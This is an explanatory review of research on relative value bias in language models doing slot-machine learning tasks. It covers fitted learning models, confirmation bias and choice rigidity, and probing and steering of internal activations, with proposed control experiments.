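According to Hayes and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo showed the strongest relative value bias overall but also the highest transfer accuracy, 84.7%. These findings are compatible because, in the eight-machine task, a model could choose wrongly on all six incongruent pairs and still get 22 of 28 choices right (79%) if it chose correctly on every other pair.

In an additional test, Hayes and colleagues cut the eight-machine task down to its two lowest-paying pairs and ran it on GPT-4-Turbo 30 times with the standard prompt and 30 times with the prompt that compares options. In the 57 runs with a valid answer, the model chose the 21-dollar machine over the 18-dollar machine only once, so it almost always chose wrongly on this pair even without the comparisons. The result also shows that the bias can appear when the model has only two pairs to keep track of.

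Hayes and colleagues infer that relative value bias does not disappear in larger models and that "it may even get worse (up to a point) with increasing model capacity". The experiment supports the first claim, at least up to GPT-4-Turbo, but the evidence for the second is weaker. Random choices lower the measured rate, so a weak model can strongly prefer former winners and still score close to the ideal, while a consistent model's score reflects its full preference. GPT-4-Turbo's higher rate may partly reflect its consistency. On the choice between 18 and 33 dollars, the other three models look more biased than GPT-4-Turbo, and when Hayes and colleagues fitted a learning model to the choices, they estimated similar levels of relative valuation for all four.

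As in the first experiment, the models made these errors even though the prompt contained all the outcomes. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2026) discusses a broader problem of this kind, a "knowing-doing gap" in which language models fail to act effectively on knowledge they have. The 2025 experiment did not include a question about what each machine paid, so it cannot show whether the models worked out the payoffs but didn't use them, or never worked them out.

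### When the trade-off would matter

Based on these results, Hayes and colleagues advise that explicit comparisons may help a model learn which option to choose if each option always competes with the same alternatives. However, they may damage the model's ability to judge an option when it appears beside new alternatives.

Suppose a company uses a language model to choose between two couriers for local parcels and between two others for international ones. A weekly record of which courier in each pair was cheaper, and by how much, would help the model as long as the pairs stayed separate. If all four couriers began to compete for the same deliveries, the model might favour one that had beaten an expensive rival over a cheaper one that had lost to an even cheaper rival.

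Hayes and colleagues built the tasks so that some options that had been relatively better were no longer the best choice after the re-pairing, and they withheld outcomes in the transfer test. They write that such conditions may be uncommon outside the laboratory, and that it remains unclear how often the bias would cause harm in real use.

A deployed model would usually keep seeing the results of its choices. In the 2026 study of humans and rats, people partly corrected their preference once they saw the results of their choices. The language models were not shown the results of theirs, so their error rates apply to the first choices after the alternatives change, before any new outcomes are recorded.

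## A learning model that measures how far outcomes are judged relatively

How often a language model chooses an option depends on both how it values outcomes and how consistently it picks the option it values more. To separate the two, Hayes and colleagues fitted a simulated learner to the choices from their five tasks, finding the settings that made the observed choices most probable. The learner consists of three formulas that psychologists also use to describe people. One setting, the relative encoding parameter ω (omega), ranges from 0, where the learner judges outcomes absolutely, to 1, where it judges them only against the others in the same round. The average estimate was 0.109 with the standard prompt and 0.257 with the comparison prompt. Both are near the absolute end of the scale but large enough to reverse some choices.

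### Scoring an outcome

The first formula turns a payoff x into a subjective value v:

v = (1 − ω) · x_abs + ω · x_rel

Both x_abs and x_rel rescale the payoff to a number from 0 to 1. For x_abs, 0 is the lowest payoff in the task so far and 1 is the highest. For x_rel, 0 is the lowest payoff in the current round and 1 is the highest. In a round with two machines, the higher payoff therefore has an x_rel of 1 and the lower has 0, whether they differ by 1 dollar or 20.

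Payoffs in the eight-machine task run from about 12 to 39 dollars, a range of 27. On that scale, 18 dollars has an x_abs of (18 − 12)/27, or 0.22, and 21 dollars has 0.33. If the 18-dollar machine won every round against its partner and the 21-dollar machine lost every round against its own, their average values would be 0.22(1 − ω) + ω and 0.33(1 − ω). These are equal when ω is 0.10, and when ω is higher, the learner assigns a higher value to the 18-dollar machine, although it pays 3 dollars less.

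A machine that always won has a higher value than one that always lost but pays d dollars more when ω exceeds d/(27 + d). The 18-dollar machine therefore has a higher value than the 27-dollar one when ω is above 0.25, and a higher value than the 33-dollar one when ω is above about 0.36. The table gives the four machines' values at the two average estimates, with a purely absolute learner for comparison.

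| Machine | Result in its old pair | ω = 0 | ω = 0.109 (standard) | ω = 0.257 (comparison) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $18 | Won | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| $21 | Lost | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| $27 | Lost | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| $33 | Lost | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.58 |

The 18-dollar and 21-dollar machines are almost tied with the standard prompt's average. With the comparison prompt's average, the 18-dollar machine is far ahead of the 21-dollar one and about level with the 27-dollar one, but well behind the 33-dollar one.

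The example leaves out the noise in the payoffs, but this hardly changes the result, because the 18-dollar machine beat its partner in about 98% of rounds in the real task. The range matters more. With 15 outcomes per machine, a typical run would span only 24 or 25 dollars, which would raise the thresholds to about 0.11, 0.27 and 0.38. The averages also have margins of error, from 0.058 to 0.160 for the standard prompt and from 0.173 to 0.340 for the comparison prompt. The standard average is therefore near the first threshold and the comparison average near the second, but neither is clearly above its threshold. Both averages cover five tasks and four language models, so they may not describe any one model in the eight-machine task.

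### Updating the estimates

The learner keeps a running estimate Q for each machine, and the second formula moves it towards each new value:

Q_new = Q_old + α · (v − Q_old)

The difference in brackets is the *prediction error*, which is how far the outcome was above or below what the learner expected. The *learning rate* α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of that error the learner corrects after each outcome. Every estimate starts at 0.5. If α is 0.5 and a machine's first outcome has a value of 0.42, its estimate moves halfway from 0.5 to 0.42, which is 0.46.

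Some versions of the learner have two learning rates. The rate α_CON applies to *confirmatory* outcomes, in which the chosen machine did better than expected or the other machine did worse. The rate α_DIS applies to *disconfirmatory* outcomes, in which the chosen machine did worse than expected or the other machine did better. A learner has a *confirmation bias* if α_CON is higher than α_DIS, because its estimates then move further when an outcome fits its current preference.

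The fitted learning rate α_CON was much higher than α_DIS with both prompts. With the standard prompt, α_CON averaged 0.488 and α_DIS 0.155. With the comparison prompt, they averaged 0.512 and 0.178. These rates barely differed between prompts, whereas ω more than doubled with the comparison prompt, an increase much too consistent across the 20 combinations of task and model to be due to chance. According to the fit, the added comparisons mainly changed how outcomes were judged and left the speed of learning about the same.

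### Turning estimates into choices

The third formula gives the probability p of choosing option a:

p(a) = exp(β · Q(a) + b · δ(a)) / the sum of the same expression over all options on offer

Here exp is the exponential function. The *inverse temperature* β sets how strongly choices follow the estimates. When β is zero, the estimates have no influence on choices, and when it is high, the learner almost always picks the machine with the higher estimate. The symbol δ(a) equals 1 if option a comes first in the prompt and 0 otherwise, so a positive b favours whichever option comes first.

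The average b was 1.178, so the learner would pick the first-listed of two equally valued machines 76% of the time. In the transfer test, where β averaged 11.1, this advantage was worth nearly 3 dollars on the 12-to-39 scale, about as much as the gap between neighbouring machines.

At these settings, the values in the table predict that with the comparison prompt, the 18-dollar machine would be chosen over the 21-dollar one 96% of the time when it came first and 68% when it came second. With the standard prompt, it would be chosen 78% and 26% of the time, so the choice would depend mostly on the order of the options. GPT-4-Turbo does not fit this average pattern. In the test with only two pairs, it almost always chose the 18-dollar machine, even with the standard prompt.

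β fell from 17.9 in the learning phase to 11.1 in the transfer test. For language models run at temperature zero, the fitted β measures how well the learner's estimates predict their choices, so the drop means that the estimates predicted choices in the new pairs less well. Hayes and colleagues suggest that the drop is a kind of forgetting, but that explanation suits people better than language models, which still had every outcome in the prompt.

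### Choosing among eight versions

Hayes and colleagues compared eight versions of the learner, one for each combination of three choices. The parameter ω is either free to vary or fixed at 0, there are either one or two learning rates, and the two phases either share one β or have separate ones. The versions have between three and six free parameters.

The researchers fitted every version separately to each combination of language model, task and prompt, pooling its 30 runs. They then ranked the versions by the *Bayesian information criterion* (BIC), which scores a version by how probable it makes the observed choices, with a penalty for each extra setting. Without the penalty, a version with more settings could always match or beat a simpler version it contains.

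In every task except win rates, versions with a free ω came out best more often than versions without one. Versions with two learning rates or two inverse temperatures also came out best more often. The fullest version without ω reproduced the preference for former winners but underestimated its size.

Hayes and colleagues checked the method by generating artificial choices from each of the eight versions and testing whether BIC could identify the version that produced them. It did so 66% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. When it selected the wrong version, it almost always selected a simpler one with the right value formula. The comparison is therefore more reliable for deciding whether the learner should include ω than for deciding how many learning rates it should have.

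They also fitted each version to 29 of the 30 runs and predicted the remaining one, leaving out each run in turn. They scored the predictions on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The ranking was very similar. Each run had its own random outcomes, so a version could not do well by fitting chance patterns in one sequence.

Data from people suggest that ω does measure how far outcomes are judged relatively. Hayes and Touchard (2026), in *A reinforcement learning and sequential sampling model constrained by gaze data*, fitted the same mixture of absolute and relative scores to data from the 50 students who had done the eight-machine task with an eye tracker. The weight on relative scores predicted errors on incongruent pairs better than any other setting in that learner. The students' weights formed two clusters, a larger one of mostly relative learners and a smaller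 one closer to absolute, so the average weight would describe few students. The averages for language models may hide similar differences.

### How confirmation bias can imitate relative valuation

The win-rates task was the exception in the model comparison, and its estimates of ω were not reliably above zero. Hayes and colleagues attribute this to the task's payoffs, which are always 0 or 1. With such payoffs, unequal learning rates can lead a learner to overvalue a former winner even if the learner scores every outcome absolutely.

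The learner usually chooses the 40% machine because it appears beside a 10% machine. A payoff of 1 from the chosen machine confirms the choice, so the machine's estimate rises at the higher rate after a 1 and falls at the lower rate after a 0. The learner usually doesn't choose the 60% machine, because it appears beside a 90% machine. A 0 from an unchosen machine confirms the choice, so that machine's estimate falls at the higher rate after a 0 and rises at the lower rate after a 1.

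An estimate stops drifting when the upward and downward moves balance:

p · α_up · (1 − Q) = (1 − p) · α_down · Q

where p is now the machine's chance of paying 1. With the average rates for the standard prompt, 0.488 and 0.155, the 40% machine's estimate settles around 0.68 and the 60% machine's around 0.32. The learner would choose the worse machine with ω at 0.

In the eight-machine task, unequal learning rates distort the estimates much less, because each machine's payoffs stay within a few dollars of its average. The same rates would eventually raise the 18-dollar machine's estimate by about half a dollar and lower the 21-dollar machine's by as much, so the 21-dollar machine would still rank higher. A lasting preference for the 18-dollar machine therefore requires another explanation, such as ω.

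Hayes and colleagues say that relative scoring is needed to explain the bias in every task except win rates. The need is less clear in the gains-and-losses task than in the eight-machine task. In the gains-and-losses task, the same rates would bring the better 10-cent machine almost level with the worse 1-euro machine. A modest ω would then be enough to reverse the choice.

### Do language models really have this confirmation bias?

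The two learning rates come from research on people. In *Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning* (Palminteri, Lefebvre and colleagues, 2017), 20 people saw the outcomes of both the option they chose and the one they rejected. They learned more from good outcomes of the chosen option and bad outcomes of the rejected one. A model with only a confirmatory and a disconfirmatory rate described their behavior better than one with four separate rates.

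*In-Context Learning Agents Are Asymmetric Belief Updaters* (Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues, 2024) reports the same pattern in Anthropic's language model Claude 1.2. When the model's record contained only the outcomes of machines it had chosen, the fitted learning rate was 0.86 for better-than-expected outcomes and 0.08 for worse-than-expected ones. Seven other models, including GPT-4 and four versions of Llama 2, also learned more from better-than-expected outcomes. When the record also included what the unchosen machine would have paid, the pattern reversed for that machine, as it had in people.

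The wording of the record greatly affected how Claude updated on outcomes. Some lines described a machine as played by "someone else" instead of "you". The fitted learner needed only one learning rate for those lines, but two for Claude's own choices. The unequal updating thus depended on text that presented an outcome as the result of Claude's own decision.

This makes the learning rates in the 2025 study harder to interpret, because its records apparently did not mark the model's choices, so the model had no past choice to confirm. A model could still favour outcomes that fit a preference it forms while reading the record, but the results of Schubert and colleagues give some reason to expect equal learning rates in that situation.

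The gap between the learning rates may instead arise because the model has no term for repeating choices. Sugawara and Katahira (2021), in *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning*, simulated a chooser that learned equally from all outcomes but tended to repeat its choices. When they fitted a model with two kinds of learning rate and no repetition term, the result looked like confirmation bias, even when the outcomes of both options were visible. In their data from people, the bias disappeared once they added a tendency to repeat that fades over several rounds. The bias remained when they used a simpler term covering only the last choice, the kind that Palminteri and colleagues had considered in 2017.

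Sugawara and Katahira also reanalysed two older human datasets and still found unequal learning rates in one of them. *Evolving choice hysteresis in reinforcement learning* (Hoxha, Sperber and Palminteri, 2025) cites a meta-analysis that detects both unequal updating and gradual repetition in people, so both explanations remain viable.

The learning model that Hayes and colleagues fitted has no term for a tendency to repeat choices. Even without that tendency, a bias toward certain letters would have the same effect. Schubert and colleagues noticed that Claude chose machines called I or U more often and avoided X, Y and Z, and removed those letters. In the 2025 experiments, each machine kept its letter for a whole run, so a language model biased toward one letter would keep choosing the same machine for reasons unrelated to its payoffs. This could result in a low fitted value of α_DIS.

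This problem affects the estimates of ω less because the letters changed at random between runs. A favoured letter therefore belonged to a former loser as often as to a former winner.

### Rigid choices in newer models

Newer language models can be very repetitive in bandit tasks. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) gave GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek 100 choices between two planets, X and Y, and showed them only the outcome of the planet they chose. When both planets gave a reward 25% of the time, the models almost always started with X, the first one named. At temperature zero, they then switched after only 3% to 9% of losses. In at least 90% of runs, they chose the same planet at least 80 times out of 100.

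Wang and colleagues fitted a learner with a single learning rate and an inverse temperature capped at 5. With equal payoffs, the learning rates were low, from 0.09 to 0.22, and the inverse temperature was at the cap for every model and setting. Wang and colleagues describe the models as learning slowly and choosing almost deterministically, so that a small early advantage leads to a fixed policy.

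That description fits the choices, but the fitted values do not fully account for them. If a model's estimate was near the true rate of 0.25 for its usual planet and near zero for the other, the learner would switch about 22% of the time even with the inverse temperature at its limit of 5. The models switched far less often. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a repetition term might explain why the inverse temperature reached its limit.

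Their learning model has no ω and their task has no transfer test, so the study does not show whether these newer language models have a relative value bias. It does show that position and repetition can dominate a language model's choices, so a term for each is worth including in future fits. Hayes and colleagues included a term for position but not for repetition.

Confirmation bias varies with the task. *DERELAB* (2026) tested how newer models revise conclusions when given new information, and found a significant confirmation bias in 17 of 19 combinations of model and reasoning type. But in an advice-taking task, *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) found that models gave too much weight to advice that opposed their first answer. Neither task involves learning payoffs, but their differing results are a reason not to treat the learning rates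 from bandit tasks as a general trait of language models.

### Similar estimates, different choices

Average estimates of ω were similar for the four language models in the 2025 study, although GPT-4-Turbo chose former winners most often. Models with similar ω can choose differently because ω describes only how far outcomes are judged relatively, and choices also depend on β, b and the learning rates.

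In the comparison column of the table, the 18-dollar machine (the former winner) has a value of 0.42 and the 21-dollar one has a value of 0.25. If we ignore the order of the options, a learner with a β of 5 would choose the former winner 71% of the time, and one with a β of 20 would choose it 97% of the time. Both learners have the same ω, but the second follows its distorted values more consistently, as GPT-4-Turbo may have done.

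However, consistency doesn't explain everything. If all four models had an ω near 0.257 in the eight-machine task, all should have preferred the 33-dollar machine to the 18-dollar one, and a lower β would only have weakened that preference. With the comparison prompt, three of them strongly preferred the 18-dollar machine. Their values in that task must have been more distorted than the average ω implies, either through a higher ω or some process that the learner lacks. Each model's average covers only ten fits, two for each task, so it can hide such differences.

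### From a good fit to a mechanism

The fitted learning model describes the language model's choices, but very different processes could produce the same choices. The learning model keeps an estimate for each machine and updates it after each outcome, while the language model processes the whole record again for every choice.

With a single learning rate α, repeated updating gives the same result as a weighted average in which each outcome counts 1 − α times as much as the one after it. A language model could produce this average by giving more weight to recent lines, without computing a prediction error. Similarly, a high ω could come from rescaling each round's payoffs, counting which machine won more often, or responding to words such as "more" and "less". In two-machine rounds, a tally of wins contains the same information as x_rel.

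Schubert and colleagues likewise note that some other process might produce the pattern in their learning rates. They propose testing the link inside a model, for instance by disabling the units that track negative prediction errors and checking whether the model becomes more optimistic.

Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, ran similar experiments on Llama 3 70B. They used sparse autoencoders, which separate a network's activity into simpler components, and found components that closely matched the prediction errors of a standard learning algorithm. Altering those components showed that they played a causal part in how the model computed errors and values. This is much stronger evidence for something like the update formula than a good fit to choices, at least in that model and on the three tasks they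 used. It does not show whether the payoffs in such an update are absolute or relative.

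## What the model's internal activations encode under each prompt

The parameter ω summarizes a language model's choices, so it cannot show whether the model computes anything like a relative value before it answers. Hayes and colleagues looked for such a value in the internal activity of gemma-7b, a small open model that Google released in 2024. Activity varied with relative value in 3% of the units they examined under the standard prompt and in 72% under the comparison prompt. The share that varied with absolute value fell from 19% to 2%. Hayes and colleagues call this evidence preliminary. The units may represent relative values, or they may only reflect which machine the model is about to pick.

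### A model without chat training

The main experiments used only models with chat or instruction training, but Hayes and colleagues used the base version of gemma-7b, which was trained only to predict text. If the bias appears in such a model, chat training cannot be its only cause.

A raw model continues text instead of following instructions, so Hayes and colleagues ended each prompt with an unfinished answer, "I would choose slot machine", and took the next letter as the model's choice. The model did the eight-machine task with 40 learning rounds, ten for each pair, followed by the usual 28 transfer choices. They ran the task 100 times with each prompt.

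With the standard prompt, gemma-7b learned little about the pairs. In the transfer test, it chose the option with higher relative value 61% of the time, close to the ideal rate of 62.5%. This rate alone shows no bias, and the preprint's appendix reports "no obvious signs" of one. But a mixture of guesses and bias could produce the same rate, so it isn't evidence of good judgement either.

With the comparison prompt, the model learned the pairs much better, and the rate rose to 91%. At that rate, it must have chosen the lower-paying machine in at least 76% of incongruent choices. Comparisons can therefore produce a strong bias without chat training. However, gemma-7b provides little evidence that a neutral record biases a raw model.

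### One regression for each unit

A language model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a list of numbers, which each layer of the model revises in turn. The list for a token at a given layer is the *hidden state*, and each number in it is the activation of one *unit*.

On every transfer choice, Hayes and colleagues recorded the hidden state of the final layer at the last token of the prompt, the word "machine". This gave them 3,072 activations for each of 2,800 choices (28 choices in each of 100 runs). They then fitted a separate linear regression for each unit:

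activation = constant + c_abs · (difference in absolute value) + c_rel · (difference in relative value) + error

Both differences are the first-listed machine's value minus the second's. Absolute value is scaled from 0 for the 15-dollar machine to 1 for the 36-dollar machine, and relative value is 1 for a former winner and 0 for a former loser. If the prompt lists the 18-dollar machine (a former winner) first and the 27-dollar machine (a former loser) second, the absolute difference is (18 − 27)/21, or −0.43, and the relative difference is 1 − 0, or 1. Across the 28 pairs, the two differences correlate at only about 0.22, so the regressions can separate their effects.

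With two coefficients tested for each of 3,072 units, some would look significant by chance, so Hayes and colleagues divided a significance level of 0.001 by the number of tests, 6,144. The table shows how many units met this stricter threshold.

| Activation varied with | Standard prompt | Comparison prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Neither value | 2,474 (81%) | 873 (28%) |
| Absolute value only | 481 (16%) | 0 (0%) |
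| Relative value only | 11 (0.4%) | 2,140 (70%) |
| Both | 106 (3%) | 59 (2%) |

The threshold excludes most chance results, but with 2,800 choices, even a weak signal can pass. A difference in value needs to explain only about 1% of the variation in a unit's activity that the other difference leaves unexplained. The 72% therefore shows that the signal was widespread in the layer, but gives little information about its strength in a typical unit.

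The average coefficients give a better idea of strength. Hayes and colleagues ignored the signs and averaged each kind of coefficient over all 3,072 units. The average was larger for absolute value with the standard prompt and larger for relative value with the comparison prompt. Measured in standard deviations of the difference between a unit's two coefficients, the gap was 0.30 with the standard prompt and 0.43 with the comparison prompt, which is small to medium by the usual conventions. The reversal is clear, but the jump from 3% to 72% makes it look larger than it is.

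The very small p-values for these gaps also call for some caution, because the tests treat the 3,072 units as independent observations. The units all belong to one layer of one model, and their activity is likely to be correlated.

### A stored value or the coming answer?

Hayes and colleagues conclude that explicit comparisons strengthen the representation of relative values in the final layer. This result is hard to interpret because the final hidden state at the last token must already contain whatever the model is about to write. As *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) explains, the model rescales that state and multiplies it by a fixed matrix to score every possible next token. *OLIVIA* (2026) relies on the same fact to improve AI agents, treating the last hidden state before an action as the input to a simple scoring rule.

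Wiegreffe and colleagues also used *activation patching* to find where models select an answer. They ran a model on two versions of a multiple-choice question with different correct letters, copied the hidden state at one layer from one run into the other, and checked whether the answer changed. In Olmo 7B Instruct, which has 32 layers, layer 24 mattered most. Later layers mostly raised the probability of a letter the model had already selected. If gemma-7b works in a similar way, it selects its answer before the final layer.

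A unit's regression coefficients could change between prompts even if it represented no value under either. For example, a unit might be active when the model is about to pick the first machine listed and carry no other information. With the comparison prompt, the model picks the machine with higher relative value 91% of the time, so this unit's activity would vary with relative value and its relative coefficient would be large. With the standard prompt, its activity would vary with whatever guided the choices there. If most units are like this, the result for the hidden units mainly repeats the result for the choices.

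Such a unit would have to encode the chosen machine's position in the list. If the program shuffled letters and positions as in the main experiments, a unit that responded only to the upcoming letter, such as H, would have no consistent relation to the first-minus-second differences.

There is good evidence that models compute which position the winning option is in, and they can encode this without encoding the option's value. Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for the larger of two numbers. When they copied activations from a run with 60 and 10 into a run with 3 and 10, the model answered 3. The copied activations encoded that the first number was larger, but not the number 60 itself. The model made this comparison in its middle layers, around layers 14 and 15.

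The hidden state at the last token can also encode more than the model's upcoming answer. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) asked seven small open models which of two numbers was larger when one was in scientific notation (for example, whether 5.7 × 10² or 580 was larger). The models answered correctly only 50% to 70% of the time. A *probe*, a simple classifier they trained on hidden states at the last token, identified the larger number more than 90% of the time. For Llama-2-7B, the probe was right 98% of the time and the model 51%.

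Part of that gap may arise because the models answered prompts that included a worked example, whereas the probes used prompts without one. Two of the models mostly copied the example's pattern by naming the second number. Even so, the probes worked well in the later layers, so a late hidden state may contain a correct comparison that the model's answer does not reflect. The activity in gemma-7b could likewise include relative values as well as the choice, but the regressions cannot separate the two.

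### Controls that would separate the two readings

The simplest control would reuse the existing data and add the model's leaning to each regression as a third predictor, measured as the difference between the probabilities it gave to the two letters. If the relative coefficients then disappeared, the units had been registering the coming choice; otherwise, they encoded something more. The transfer test has enough variation for this because in 12 of the 28 pairs, the machines have equal relative value but the model must still pick one. In the other 16, it passed over the relatively better machine in about 144 of 1,600 choices with the comparison prompt.

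Another control would keep the record the same but ask for the machine that pays less in half of the prompts. A unit that encodes the value of the first machine relative to the second should respond the same way to both questions, but if it encodes the answer the model is about to give, its response should reverse.

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small models to complete patterns under two rules. One rule required the model to repeat the first of two symbols, and the other required it to repeat the second. They trained a probe at the final position under one rule and applied it under the other. In early layers, the probe still identified the symbol's role in the pattern, whichever rule was in force. In later layers, it identified the correct answer, which depended on the rule. A study of the final layer alone would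 therefore have found mostly the answer.

This suggests also looking at gemma-7b's earlier layers and at earlier positions in the text, such as the words that name each machine. Signals there would be better candidates for values because they appear before the model has chosen.

Analyzing earlier layers would also help to interpret the fall in the share of units that encode absolute value, from 19% to 2%. The preprint describes this fall as a suppression of information about absolute value, but middle layers may still encode the payoffs, with little influence on the answer. The final layer may also encode them in a form that the method misses because it tests each unit separately. A probe combines all the units and can pick up a signal too faint to detect in any one of them.

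### Agents that encode a value and choose against it

Even a well-controlled probe shows only what information a hidden state contains. To find out whether the model uses that information, researchers have to change the activations and check whether the model's choices also change, which the gemma-7b analysis did not do.

Luo, Pan and colleagues did both in *Represented but Not Used* (November 2026). They tested Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-32B and GPT-OSS-20B as agents, which act step by step towards a goal. In one task, the agent had to find its way across a small grid while seeing only the neighbouring cells. In the other, it had to buy a suitable product in a simulated online shop. The value of a move on the grid was the remaining distance to the goal on the map revealed so far. In the shop, the value of clicking on a product was the average final score over 40 simulated continuations.

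Luo and colleagues trained probes to read these values from the agent's hidden states before it wrote anything, and compared the action with the highest value in each probe's output with the action the agent chose.

| Share of decisions | Grid | Shop |
|---|---|---|
| Probe right, agent wrong | 34–58% | 40–44% |
| Agent right, probe wrong | 0.1–1.8% | 8–13% |

The ranges cover the three models. On the grid, the probe used the last token of the prompt, as in the gemma-7b study, but the information it decoded was mostly in intermediate layers. This information cannot have been only the agent's next action, because the agent often did something other than what the probe decoded.

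A probe can also produce values that the model never computed. Luo and colleagues trained their probe on correct values, and other probes could decode nearly the whole map from the same hidden states, so the value probe may have computed some of the values from the map. As evidence against a simple shortcut, they report that the probe also ranked moves correctly when an obstacle made the direct route wrong.

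They then tried to push the agents towards the better action by editing the hidden state. Edits along the direction that the probe used to read value had weak and inconsistent effects. A second method, which they call Natural Value Transport, worked better. On the grid, they compared many pairs of prompts that differed only in whether one cell was marked as blocked or free. They recorded how the decoded values and the activations changed together, and used this to estimate which change in activations accompanies a given change in value. In later layers, edits based on these estimates shifted preferences towards the better action more consistently than random edits of the same size.

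With these edits applied throughout a task, Qwen2.5-7B reached the goal on 30% of grid maps, up from 14%, and Qwen2.5-32B's average score in the shop rose from 0.358 to 0.452. The edits may change more than value, since marking a cell as blocked also changes what the model encodes about the map. The results still show that late activity associated with value can influence choices, even where the probe's own direction has little effect.

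For gemma-7b, this means that the units with the largest relative coefficients are not necessarily the ones that cause the bias. The final layer encodes almost no absolute value, but this doesn't show that the model failed to compute the payoffs. It may have encoded them in earlier layers and still made choices that went against them, as the agents did.

### A direction that can steer choices without normally guiding them

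Even if pushing gemma-7b's hidden state along a direction that matched relative value made the model choose former winners more often, this would not show that the model normally relies on that direction. In *Same Outcome, Different Readout* (September 2026), Li, Chen and colleagues demonstrated the difference between a direction that can change a model's choices and one the model normally uses.

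Li and colleagues had models move through a text maze in which an unavoidable wind carried the model to a tile worth either +15 or −15 points. In half of the runs, the model received a message naming the destination three steps ahead. The researchers subtracted the average hidden state after bad outcomes from the average after good ones to get a "good–bad" direction.

In Qwen3-4B, adding a realistic amount of the good–bad direction to the hidden state changed 3.8% of the model's moves, while random directions of the same size changed at most 1%. The announcements themselves changed far more, about 41% of moves when the news was bad and 24% when it was good. Removing the direction only reduced the difference in behaviour after good and bad news from 0.313 to 0.303. The direction could therefore steer the model, but the model's ordinary response to the news hardly depended on it at the layer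 tested. Because the direction was removed only at the current token, the news could still have affected the decision by another route.

The direction's reading also varied for the same outcome. A direction fitted on score changes written as numbers worked almost as well on changes written as sentences. But a direction fitted on announced outcomes kept only 24% to 55% of its advantage over guessing, depending on the model, when applied to unannounced ones, even when the score change just shown was the same in both cases. Swapping the earlier announcement for its opposite reversed the reading in Qwen3-4B, while swapping the report of where the model had landed had little effect.

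Li and colleagues then trained the same model on mazes with rewards. The direction became much better at predicting future reward, and removing it at three layers reduced the response to the news by 19%, compared with 2% before this training. The direction's reading still depended on whether the outcome had been announced. Training can therefore change how much a model relies on a value-like direction, so a result from one version of a model may not hold for the next.

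The dependence on history matters for comparing prompts because a standard record and a comparison record report the same payoffs in different ways. Hayes and colleagues fitted their regressions separately for each prompt, so units that passed under both may not have encoded value the same way in each. A direct check would fit a value direction with one prompt and test it with the other.

### Testing whether a relative value causes the bias

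Demircan and colleagues ran a removal test on Llama 3 70B in a task where the model learns from rewards. In block 34 of the model's 80 blocks, they found a component that correlated with prediction errors at 0.58. When they set it to zero, the model earned less in a game of two successive choices, and its choices became less like those of a standard learning algorithm. Removing the component in the same block that was least related to prediction errors did not make the model's choices less like the algorithm's.

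The same approach could test the role of relative value in the slot-machine task. Researchers would find a component that varies with relative value under the comparison prompt, remove it, and offer the model the 18-dollar and 21-dollar machines again. If the model switched to the 21-dollar machine, and removing an unrelated component made no difference, its preference for the 18-dollar machine, the former winner, would depend on the relative-value component. Researchers could also copy that component's activity from a run with the comparison prompt into a run with the standard prompt and see whether the bias appeared.

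If editing the hidden states failed to change the choice, the result would be harder to interpret. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, used the hidden states of GPT-OSS-20B to predict fairly well how decided the model was about its next move in a grid. But editing those states to produce a particular move succeeded in only 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random edit. Replacing the whole hidden state over 12 tokens at the best layer they tested produced the intended move in 21% of cases. Adding one sentence to the model's reasoning, stating that its second-ranked move was correct, changed its preferred move in at least 62% of cases, even when it had been almost certain. Okcu and colleagues do not conclude that the model ignores the information they edited, since other layers or other kinds of edit might have worked.

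## Which part of the comparison wording changes the choice

Researchers can also look for the cause of the bias by editing the prompt instead of the hidden states. The comparison prompt gives a model no new facts, so its effect must come from how it presents the facts the model already has. When machine B pays 19 dollars and machine E pays 15, the added text contains a number (4 dollars), a comparative word ("more" or "less"), and a statement of which machine did better. Hayes and colleagues added all three at once, so their results do not show which one matters.

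The four main explanations are that the models respond to the words themselves, that they count wins instead of averaging payoffs, that they reproduce human preferences from their training text, and that they repeat their own earlier choices. Counting wins fits the evidence best, and repeating earlier choices cannot explain the effect in the 2024 experiments.

### Whether "more" and "less" steer the answer

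Every line of the comparison record names both machines. About half the lines describe the winner as paying more than the loser, and the rest describe the loser as paying less than the winner. The word "more" therefore appears near both names equally often, so a model can't favour the winner just because "more" appears near its name. It has to identify which machine the word describes.

Comparative words can bias a model's answers in other tasks. In *More or Less Wrong*, Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi (2025) built the MathComp benchmark from 300 pairs of short arithmetic problems. One problem might give the hours Person A spends cleaning each week, and the other the hours Person B spends. The model has to answer whether Person B's total is "more", "less" or "equal" compared with Person A's.

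Each pair comes in 14 versions. Two are neutral, and the other 12 add one of the three words, either in a question ("Did Person A spend more...") or in a hint ("Person A often spends more..."), at the beginning or the end of the prompt. To measure whether a word pulls answers towards itself, Shafiei and colleagues calculate a directional error rate for each answer y:

directional error rate for y = number of times the model wrongly answers y / number of problems for which y is wrong

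"More" is the wrong answer to 213 of the 300 problems. With a neutral prompt, Claude Sonnet 3.7 answered "more" to 56 of those 213 (26%).

The benchmark covered six models, tested in May 2025, with a larger and a smaller one from each of three families: GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Haiku 3.5, and Qwen2.5 with 7 billion and 3 billion parameters. When they answered in one word, most already leaned towards "more" under the neutral prompt, with error rates as high as 93%. Adding a comparative word generally increased errors towards that word. Wrong "equal" answers were rare under the neutral prompt but reached 94% in one case when the prompt contained "equal". The larger models usually drifted less.

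The detailed results for Claude Sonnet 3.7 do not fit this general pattern. The table shows its error rate towards "more".

| Added text | At the beginning | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| None (neutral) | 26% | 46% |
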